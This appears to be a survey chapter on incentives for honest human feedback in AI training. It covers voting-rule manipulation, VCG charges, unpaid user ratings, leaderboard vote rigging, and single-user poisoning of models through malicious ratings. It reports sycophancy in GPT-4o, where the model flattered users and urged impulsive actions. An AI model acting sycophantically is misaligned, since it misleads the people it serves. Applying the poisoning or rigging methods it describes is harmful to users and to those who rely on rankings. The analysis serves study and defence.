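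Suppose five annotators each compare answers A, B and C in pairs. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. B's two supporters can change the result by claiming to prefer C to A, a trick known as burying.

| Comparisons won | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B's supporters bury A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now comes first, although three of the five annotators still say they prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from known results in voting theory about the Borda count, and did not observe annotators acting on it.

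Burying can backfire. Suppose that, of the three annotators who don't support B, two rank the answers A, C, B and one ranks them C, A, B. Honest reports give A seven wins and B and C four each. If B's supporters bury A, then C, the answer they like least, wins with six. B's supporters therefore need to know roughly how the other annotators rank the answers before they lie.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests switching to rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the answer that beats every other answer head to head. In the table, A is that answer with or without the lie.

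Whether burying works also depends on what the developer does with the scores. If the finished model always gives the highest-scoring answer, B's supporters get what they want. Suppose instead that the model chooses between two of the three answers at a time, picking each with the probability the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

| How often the model gives each answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
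| Everyone honest | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| B's supporters bury A | 40% | 47% | 13% |

The lie replaces some A answers with C answers without making B more common, so B's supporters are worse off. This is why *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* finds that RLHF is close to strategyproof when annotators make plain choices. The result applies to a model that faces the same mix of choices in use as in training and picks answers in proportion to the annotators' votes. Ordinary RLHF pushes the model towards high-scoring answers but limits how far it can move, so it falls somewhere between the two cases.

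### What voting theory rules out

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem affects nearly every voting rule. Their result, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, applies when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. The only strategyproof rule is then a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ranking or chooses between two fixed options. One such rule picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favorite option. No voter gains by misreporting their favorite, but a single voter with unusual preferences may decide the outcome.

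The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options because only two options can win. It also doesn't apply to the median, because people who choose a point on a scale don't hold every possible ranking of the points. For example, nobody whose ideal caution level is 8 prefers 2 to 5.

### One liar among honest annotators

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. In their setup, each annotator judges a fixed set of comparisons. Every answer has measurable features, such as detail and warmth, and an annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of those features. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across annotators but doesn't know each annotator's weights.

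Small examples show that existing methods are open to manipulation. In one, answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. There are two annotators, Ana, who cares only about detail, and Ben, who cares only about warmth.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
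| Ana, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Ana's lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Ana prefers B, but a developer who maximizes the total chooses A if she is honest and B if she lies. The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do as well as possible for the least satisfied annotator. If Ben puts a weight of 0.5 each on detail and warmth, A is worth 0.5 to both annotators and wins. When Ana pretends to dislike warmth, she appears to get nothing from A. That would make her the least satisfied annotator, so the method chooses B.

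A single liar can do far more harm than this. Suppose four annotators value usefulness at one point per unit, while a fifth, Eve, values only advertising slogans, also at one point per unit. Answer A has 9.999 units of usefulness and nothing else. Answer B has no usefulness, 0.1 units of slogans, and 9.9995 units of decorative formatting, which nobody values. With honest reports, A wins by 39.996 points to 0.1. But if the method accepts weights as high as 4, Eve can claim a weight of 4 on formatting, which raises B's apparent value to 39.998 points and makes it win. Eve gains 0.1 points, and the other four lose 39.996 points between them.

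The developer could prevent this outcome by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall strength, so that Eve can't outweigh four people. But Ana's lie would still work after rescaling, by 0.53 points to 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that a strategyproof training method can choose answers that are far worse for the annotators than the best available. If each answer is a feature of its own, annotators can hold any ranking, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, and a strategyproof method must either follow one annotator, the dictator, or only ever consider two answers. Suppose the dictator is one of five annotators and values answer X at 1 point and answer Y at 0.99, while the other four value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method chooses X, for a total welfare of about 1 point, when Y would have given 4.99. A method that only ever considers two answers does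 even worse when everyone wants something else. With k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. For a team of 40, as OpenAI had in 2022, that is 2.5%.

This bound describes the worst case, and real disagreements may be much milder. *Algorithmic Impact* examined a rule that answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. In theory, the welfare loss from this rule has no limit, because a majority with mild preferences can override a minority with a great deal at stake. But when the paper calculated the loss using people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much each consideration mattered, not about whether it counted for or against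 an option. These participants had no reason to lie, so the results measure how much welfare the rule loses, not how much manipulation it prevents.

### A median for many features

To avoid the 1/k bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to models with many features. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, starts with a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each annotator, which is the set of feature weights that makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature. Each estimate has a margin of error, so many medians are possible, and the developer picks the model with the best worst-case performance across them.

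The algorithm also assumes that the developer can set each feature's average level anywhere within a range without affecting the others. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative, so each feature becomes a separate vote between two options. An annotator who likes warmth can't make the model warmer by exaggerating, and claiming to dislike warmth can only make the model less warm.

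Real features often conflict. For example, a model can't be as brief and as detailed as possible at once. If the developer can only choose between answers A and B from Ana's example, the median is no longer strategyproof. Suppose a third annotator, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
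| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Median, all honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Median if Ana claims a weight of 3 on detail | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |

By exaggerating her love of detail, Ana gets B, although Ben and Cleo both prefer A.

Even when the extra assumption holds, the guarantee is approximate. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be each annotator's best choice whatever the others did. But the developer estimates the weights from noisy choices, and an error can turn a slightly positive median negative, so an annotator may still gain by lying. The researchers prove that the most an annotator can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons roughly halves the limit. The comparisons also have to cover every direction in which a lie might push the model, not just the answers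 a good model would give.

The guarantee on the model's quality is harder to use because adding annotators shrinks one part of the possible loss but increases another in proportion to their number. If the number of annotators doubled, each would have to judge about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The claim that the algorithm approaches the best model also depends on the median approaching the average as the group grows. That happens when tastes are spread evenly around the middle but not when they are lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain ten. Mentioning them is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but the median user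 loses a point, and recruiting more annotators doesn't change that. The Borda count has the same weakness, since a click doesn't show how much someone stands to gain or lose.

### Charging people for their effect on others

People can use money to express how much an outcome matters to them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

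Suppose three clinics share a chatbot, which can be frank or cautious. The frank version is worth $7,000 to North and nothing to the other two. The cautious version is worth $4,000 to East, $1,000 to West and nothing to North. The frank version wins by $7,000 to $5,000. If North had not taken part, East and West would have had the cautious version, so North pays the $5,000 they lose and comes out $2,000 ahead.

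| Clinic's lie | Result | Charge | Value to the clinic | Clinic's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North values the frank version at $3,000 but claims $7,000 | Frank | $5,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| East values the cautious version at $4,000 but claims $8,000 | Cautious | $6,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |

As in a second-price auction, a clinic's report doesn't affect the price it pays for changing the result, so the clinic does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

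Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt this rule to AI training in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. They consider a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members, and the company maximizes total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without charges, a group that values every answer, but not equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favorite answer. With VCG-style charges, honest reporting is each group's best strategy, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

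To calculate a group's charge, the company has to know what model it would have trained without that group, which takes an extra training run for each group. The company can save money by using intermediate versions of the model from the main run instead, but it then loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves that guarantee, but the company may end up paying some groups instead of charging them.

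Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humor. Without charges, a group could get a model that suited it better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With charges, honesty gave the best result in every case. The tests used reward models in place of people and tried only these two kinds of lie.

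In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) study annotators who report how strongly they favor each answer. One rule they consider takes the lowest support anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one annotator favors answer A by 60 to 40 and everyone else favors answer B by 80 to 20. Honest reports give A 33%. If A's supporter claims to favor it by 87 to 13, A gets about 60%, the share that person wanted, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues prove that VCG-style charges remove the incentive to do this, but their experiments don't test the charges.

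They suggest that a government could collect such charges as a tax, or that AI companies could adjust annotators' pay. A business might accept being charged for its effect on other customers. An annotator earning $15 an hour would be much less likely to accept a deduction, which also can't exceed the wage. The developer could raise everyone's base pay to make room for deductions. But the charges are largest for people whose views change the result, so annotators with unusual opinions could still earn less than their colleagues.

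Annotators would also struggle to say what a small change to a chatbot is worth to them in dollars. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) estimates such values from pairwise choices, and applies the method to paying households to shift their electricity use. The paper proves that the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of choices each person makes. But the method requires knowing in advance how consistently people choose. Someone who picks option A 88% of the time might have a strong preference and poor concentration, or a weaker preference and good concentration, and the charge should differ between the two cases.

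VCG charges also fail against groups that coordinate, because they guarantee only that no one gains by lying alone. If East and West each claim that the cautious version is worth $10,000, it wins by $20,000 to $7,000. Either claim alone would have been enough for it to win, so neither clinic pays anything.

### Influence that people can lose

Hao and Duan (2024) replace money with influence in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Annotators report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer averages their reports, giving some people more weight than others. The developer then releases the model and learns from customers which answer was really better. After each round, it updates every annotator's weight:

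new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The rule works like a quadratic scoring rule in which the reward is influence. The constant α controls how quickly people lose influence, and its recommended value for five annotators and 100 rounds is about 0.12. Suppose an annotator always thinks that one answer has a 70% chance of being better. Reporting 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. After 100 rounds, an annotator who reports honestly can expect about three times as much weight as one who claims to be certain.

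Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximizes an annotator's expected weight, and that the developer's average error per round approaches that of the best annotator. A simple average doesn't achieve this because it never gives more weight to the more accurate annotators. The median also fails in their setting, although it worked for the five people choosing a caution level, who cared about the chatbot's behavior. Hao and Duan assume instead that each annotator wants the developer to choose their own report, so under the median rule they all converge on the same number, whether or not they believe it.

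That assumption is a problem when people want to steer the model, because they care about weight only as a way to influence it. Such a person could report honestly for 99 rounds to build up influence, then use it all on a lie in the last round, when there is no future weight to lose.

The method also needs a correct answer to check reports against, so it has the same difficulty with matters of taste as golden questions. If the developer treats the majority's choice as correct, honest annotators in the minority lose influence. Hao and Duan tested the method on simulated annotators with randomly generated preferences and correct answers, so the test doesn't address either problem.

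### How far the proofs reach

The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features matters more for the solutions than for the warnings. A training method that has to work for every kind of preference also has to work for simple ones, so the examples of Ana and Eve and the 1/k bound still apply when preferences can be more complicated. The median algorithm's guarantee doesn't carry over in this way. *Algorithmic Impact* relies on the same assumption for its guarantees, which hold exactly only if the developer keeps the features fixed and trains only their weights. When training also changes the features, as it often does in large models, the guarantees are approximate, and how accurate they are is unknown.

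The warnings may instead overstate how well people can manipulate a model. A method fails to be strategyproof if even one lie would benefit the liar in one situation, whether or not anyone could find that lie. For her lie to work, Eve has to know which features nobody cares about, how highly the others value usefulness, and how large a weight the method accepts. None of these studies observed real annotators trying to find such lies. Contractors who deliberately pick the worst answer don't need this knowledge, but they want to damage the model rather than bring it closer to their own views.

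Other lies are easy to come up with. The person who wants a caution level of 8 only has to guess that the average will be lower, and a group that wants a chatbot to favor its party can choose the partisan answer every time. A developer can make manipulation harder by not explaining how it combines reports and by assigning comparisons at random, but neither measure helps much when annotators can already tell which answer supports their side.

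## Why would unpaid users rate answers honestly?

Most users who rate chatbot answers have little reason to lie or to take care, because nobody pays them and one vote barely changes anything. An annotator on a team of 40 can noticeably shift a model, but an ordinary user of a popular chatbot usually can't. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or pick the better of two answers when the product shows both. Others vote on public sites between answers from two unnamed models.

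Suppose a better chatbot would be worth $50 a year to a user, and one click has a one-in-ten-million chance of producing it. The click is then worth 0.0005 cents to that user. Spending a minute on a second answer costs 20 cents' worth of time, 40,000 times as much. Users who spend that minute must have another reason, such as curiosity or a need for the better answer.

Users need the answers they ask for, which gives them an advantage over paid annotators. Someone who asks how to fix their own program will read the answer anyway and often find out whether it works. *Users as Annotators* describes users as the best experts on answers to their own questions. But a developer can't tell which users applied that expertise before rating an answer.

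### When an unpaid answer is truthful

Governments survey the public about plans such as a new water supply, and economists have long argued over whether to believe the answers. *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) used standard economic theory to predict how a self-interested person would respond to such a survey.

In the theory of consequential survey questions, people have a reason to answer truthfully only if they think their answers might influence a decision and they care how it turns out. Even a tiny chance of influence is enough. If people think nobody will use the answers, or don't care about the result, every answer leaves them equally well off. They may still tell the truth, but the theory doesn't predict that they will.

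People who do care about a decision may lie to influence it. Carson and Groves (2010) explain in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* that a suitably designed question with two options removes this temptation, as a majority vote does, but that a third option can bring it back. For example, someone who prefers C to A and A to B, and who thinks C has little support, may do better to choose A than to risk getting B.

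The answer also has to be binding. When people are asked whether they would buy a new product, they have a reason to say yes even if they are doubtful, because a yes makes the product more likely to go on sale and they can decide later whether to pay for it.

Carson and Groves cite a Rhode Island survey in which 48% of respondents favored a water-supply measure at a price of $250. In a later binding referendum at the same price, 46% of voters supported it. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) reports a field experiment on voting for a public good, and its results also fit the theory. But a $250 charge gives people more reason to think about their answer than a chatbot's tone does.

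The formats for collecting user feedback meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Format | Does the user expect the answer to matter? | Options | How honesty can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Often not | Up, down or no click | A user may reject a good answer in the hope of a better one |
| Two answers side by side in a product | Perhaps | Two | The developer may use the choice to score other answers too |
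| Public vote between anonymous models | Only if the user cares about the ranking | Two on screen, but hundreds of models in the ranking | A supporter of one model may vote against its rivals |

A side-by-side choice comes closest to being incentive compatible, especially if the conversation continues from the chosen answer, because users then have an immediate reason to pick the one they want. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the button doesn't specify an alternative. A user who finds an answer fairly good could honestly click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, depending on what they compare it with.

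In public votes, visitors who don't care about the ranking have no reason to lie but, according to the theory, no reason to be truthful either. Visitors who want a particular model to win may gain by voting dishonestly, because there are far more than two possible winners. Only visitors who just want an accurate ranking have a clear reason to vote honestly.

None of these conditions makes people careful. A one-in-ten-million chance of influence is enough to make an honest rating better than a lie, but far too small to make it worth the effort of reading the answers instead of guessing.

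### Honest clicks and a flattering model

Even honest users who read every word can teach a model to behave badly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

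OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the clicks alone caused.

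Users' honest ratings can still train a model to flatter them. Suppose 100 people with risky business plans see an answer that praises the plan, and 85 like it. Another 100 see an answer that points out the risks, and 60 like it. A model trained on these ratings will learn to praise risky plans. The people who heard about the risks may be better off a year later, but they rated the answer within a minute of reading it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

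OpenAI had run an A/B test of the update with a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. These tests compare a new model with the current one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. But the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to please users.

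The automated evaluations generally looked good too, though none of those required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It now says it will block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

### What a thumbs-up measures

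Meta ran into similar trouble with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The researchers trained separate models to predict what users would do after each reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

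In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the team's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' preferences. The team still concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could raise them without giving better replies. It identified four biases.

| What users do | What a model learns from it |
|---|---|
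| They skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and click on the final answer | To give long answers instead of asking questions |
| They often click at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries | To flatter people and wish them good night |
| They give different proportions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down in different activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation | To score the activity instead of the reply |
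| They are already pleased or annoyed by earlier replies | To score the mood of the conversation instead of the latest reply |

Honest clicks can mislead because users are more likely to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Suppose each conversation has ten replies, and users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the first nine and 5% of the last, whatever the reply says. A pleasantry such as "have a good night" appears in 5% of the earlier replies and 60% of the last ones. Replies with a pleasantry then get a thumbs-up 3.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. The pleasantries caused none of these clicks, but a model trained on the clicks would learn that pleasantries nearly triple the chance of approval.

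Nie and colleagues say that this bias reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, although OpenAI's account of the problem doesn't cover when in a conversation users click. A developer that knew about the bias could reduce it by comparing only replies from the same stage of a conversation.

Meta uses the clicks more cautiously. Its system generates several replies to each message, ranks them, and keeps the best one as a training example if it scores high enough. The predicted thumbs-up is one extra score in the ranking, while annotators' preferences remain the main reward. Training on these selected replies limits the damage because the model only learns to imitate the best replies that existing models already write, whereas reinforcement learning would keep pushing it toward higher-scoring replies.

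The team had already over-optimized a model for a score. One reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. When Meta released version 12, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues treat this as a general case of overfitting to a reward model, so it is weak evidence against thumbs-up data in particular.

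Meta also judged its models mainly by engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Flattery may raise engagement as well as clicks, so the results don't show whether Meta's caution made the characters more honest with users. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could reflect better conversation or more flattery.

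### What written complaints add

A developer may still learn things from feedback that it can't learn elsewhere, even if that feedback is a poor training target. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied the complaints and corrections that people type during a conversation.

For one experiment, the researchers had a language model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. It might reverse cause and effect, for example, or leave out a detail that made a command safe to run. The same model wrote a complaint about each error, as a user might. That model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with or without seeing the complaint. A second experiment used 1,000 examples with real complaints from public collections of conversations.

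| Source of the problem | Model improving the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversation | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversation | Small | 26% | 53% |

Even the large model missed problems that a complaint helped it fix. The researchers took the cases in which only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which version was better. For the large model's answers, the judge chose the fixed version in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. Some of its other verdicts were ties. A developer who uses an AI judge to decide whether user feedback helps may therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

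The experiment with planted errors is the stronger evidence for the value of complaints, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. In the real conversations, an answer counted as fixed if an AI judge rated it as addressing the complaint. A model given the complaint will address it more often than one that isn't, whether or not the user was right. The judge's ratings also agreed only modestly with a human annotator's, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

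People who type a correction usually have a better reason to be honest than people who click a button, because saying what is wrong makes them more likely to get a better answer right away. But they want an answer that suits them, which may not suit others. In one test, a model judged that only 47.9% of real complaints should apply to everyone with the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan has given honest feedback, but applying it to everyone would make the recipe worse for many other people.

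### Working out who took care

Golden questions don't help with clicks inside a product, because the developer doesn't choose what users ask. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing users two answers side by side, from models known to differ in quality. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more than half the time, and careless users about half the time. Under the same coin-flip model of partial care used for paid annotators, a user with care level η picks the stronger model's answer with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is the probability that a careful person prefers it.

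For one pair of models in the paper's experiments, μ was 74%. A user with a care level of 0.98 would choose the stronger model 73.5% of the time, and one with a care level of 0.2 would do so 54.8% of the time.

The developer doesn't know anyone's level of care, so it has to estimate the levels from users' choices. Suppose it starts by guessing that 80% of users have a level of 0.98 and the other 20% have a level of 0.2. It can then calculate how likely each user is to belong to the careful group, given 50 of that user's choices.

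| Times the user chose the stronger model | Probability that the user is careful |
|---|---|
| 25 out of 50 | 1% |
| 30 out of 50 | 38% |
| 35 out of 50 | 97% |

If these were the only three users, the developer would replace its guess of 80% with their average probability, 45%. It would also adjust each group's level of care to better fit the users' choices, weighting each user by their probability of belonging to that group. The developer then alternates between recalculating the probabilities and making these adjustments until the numbers settle, a method called expectation-maximization. Finally, it drops the users who seem least careful and trains on everyone else's choices.

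The researchers tried this on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each and dropped the least careful fifth of the users. The next table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| How often careful users prefer the stronger model | Trained on all users | Trained after dropping users | Trained after dropping users by their true level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
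| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (both answers from the same model) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Dropping the careless users helped, except when both answers came from the same model and the choices gave no information about how careful users were. A larger gap between the models makes careless users easier to spot, but very weak answers are less useful for training.

These simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real users may not. The developer also needs a good estimate of μ. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully careful if μ is 60%, or nearly careless if μ is 100%. The researchers suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ, but with 30 comparisons, an estimate of 74% could easily be off by eight percentage points.

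Some careful users will also look careless. If a user asks easy questions that both models answer well, their choices will split close to 50–50. The researchers suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account. Neither would help with a user who reads both answers and prefers the weaker model's plainer style. A user who always picks the longer answer, on the other hand, will look careful if the stronger model writes longer answers.

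Dropping careless users improves the data but doesn't give anyone a reason to take more care. The researchers mention credits or badges as possible rewards for attentive feedback. But if users earn the reward by choosing the stronger model's answer, they will do best by guessing which answer that is, even when they prefer the other one.

### Voters with a favorite

Chatbot Arena, now known as LMArena, is a public site where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from all the votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings affect publicity, funding and revenue. A company that makes a model therefore has far more at stake than an ordinary visitor.

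In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers to simulate dishonest voting on a copy of its past votes. They assumed that a dishonest voter could recognize the favored model's answers 95% of the time, which they had found feasible despite the anonymity.

| Starting rank | Target rank | Dishonest votes needed | Comparisons the voter must go through |
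|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129 | 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

So few votes are enough because models close together in the ranking often have nearly equal scores. The model in second place had about 20,000 votes. If it had won half of them, another 700 wins would raise its share from 50% to 51.7%, which could take it past a rival only slightly ahead. There are many more comparisons than votes because the site picks models at random and the favorite rarely appears.

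A dishonest voter can also help a favorite model by voting in comparisons between its rivals, because the Bradley-Terry formula links all the scores. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes and full knowledge of which models were answering, models rose about ten places on average, but only four when the voter used only comparisons that included the favorite.

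Fleisig and colleagues studied a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes raised many models by two or three places, and manipulating up to 10% raised some by as many as 20. They also tested two tactics that need no dishonest votes. Asking questions that suit a particular model raised some models by up to 15 places, and so did adding other models to the ranking. Combining the two tactics raised one model by 45 places.

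Those tactics would work even under a perfectly strategyproof voting rule. Every voter could judge the two answers they see honestly, and the ranking would still be misleading because someone had chosen the questions or the competitors to favor one model.

The number of votes needed to move a model grows in proportion to the size of the ranking. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so a change that takes 2,000 votes in the smaller set might take about 100,000 there. The number also depends on the model's position. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a group with similar scores were among the easiest to move, which helps explain why Min and colleagues needed only hundreds of votes in some cases.

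All three studies simulated manipulation using past votes and did not alter the live rankings. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no attempts to manipulate the site. The simulations show that manipulation is possible but do not show that it has distorted the published rankings.

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on Chatbot Arena would cost about $440 if the site had no defenses. The site already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and its developers were adding a login. A login makes each extra account cost something, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. The site can also look for people whose votes differ from those of ordinary visitors, though a voter who follows the public ranking on most comparisons may go undetected. Publishing a slightly altered ranking helps expose these imitators, but it gives everyone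 else less accurate information.

Other defenses change how the site counts votes. Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignores votes against a clear favorite. Even with the filter at its strictest setting, their most effective vote-rigging strategies still raised a model six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes from people with unusual preferences, such as the quarter of visitors who disagree when three-quarters prefer one model to another.

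Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly. To limit the effect of selected questions, they suggest sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a subject doesn't count for more because it has more questions.

### When one user is enough

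Moving a popular model in a ranking takes many votes because thousands of other people have voted on it. On an obscure subject, however, one user may supply nearly all the feedback a model receives. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user, using only ordinary prompts and ratings, could change a model's answers for everyone.

In tests on two small open models, a few hundred malicious ratings could lead a model to repeat invented facts or false financial news, or to write insecure code. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal the damage. The effect appeared both when training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and when it used choices between pairs of answers.

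Malicious ratings made up a tenth of the training data in some of these experiments, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. A smaller share may also be enough, since Hillel and colleagues cite recent research in which the success of such attacks depended on the number of malicious examples, not on their share of the data. Even so, the experiments don't show that the attack would work on a commercial product whose developer screens feedback before using it.

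Most users have too little influence to make lying worthwhile, but that doesn't protect against someone who cares about one narrow subject and is willing to rate hundreds of answers. Hillel and colleagues urge developers to audit user feedback and be more cautious about training on it unfiltered. A developer could also limit how many ratings it accepts from one account on the same subject. But a doctor who corrects a chatbot's mistake about a rare disease may leave the same pattern of ratings as someone planting a false claim, so the developer also has to check whether the claim is true.

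## Do deliberative panels give members reasons to speak their minds?

A deliberative panel is a group of ordinary people who learn about a question, consider one another's views and then give their judgment. Each member of a five-person panel has far more influence than a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, and so has more reason to think carefully but also more to gain by misleading the others. Members may also care what the others think of them.

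Organisers usually pick members by lot or by quotas for age, gender and region, so that the panel resembles the public. Members read a briefing, discuss the question or exchange written views, and then vote or fill in a questionnaire. The developer turns the results into training data, rules for a model or advice for its staff.

### Three kinds of panel

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help write a chatbot's rules. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and nonsensical statements, leaving 275.

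Polis sorted the members into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

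A model trained on these rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well at language and math. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas.

Meta's Community Forums use live discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about chatbots. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Members talked in small groups by video, questioned experts, and answered the same questionnaire before and after the event.

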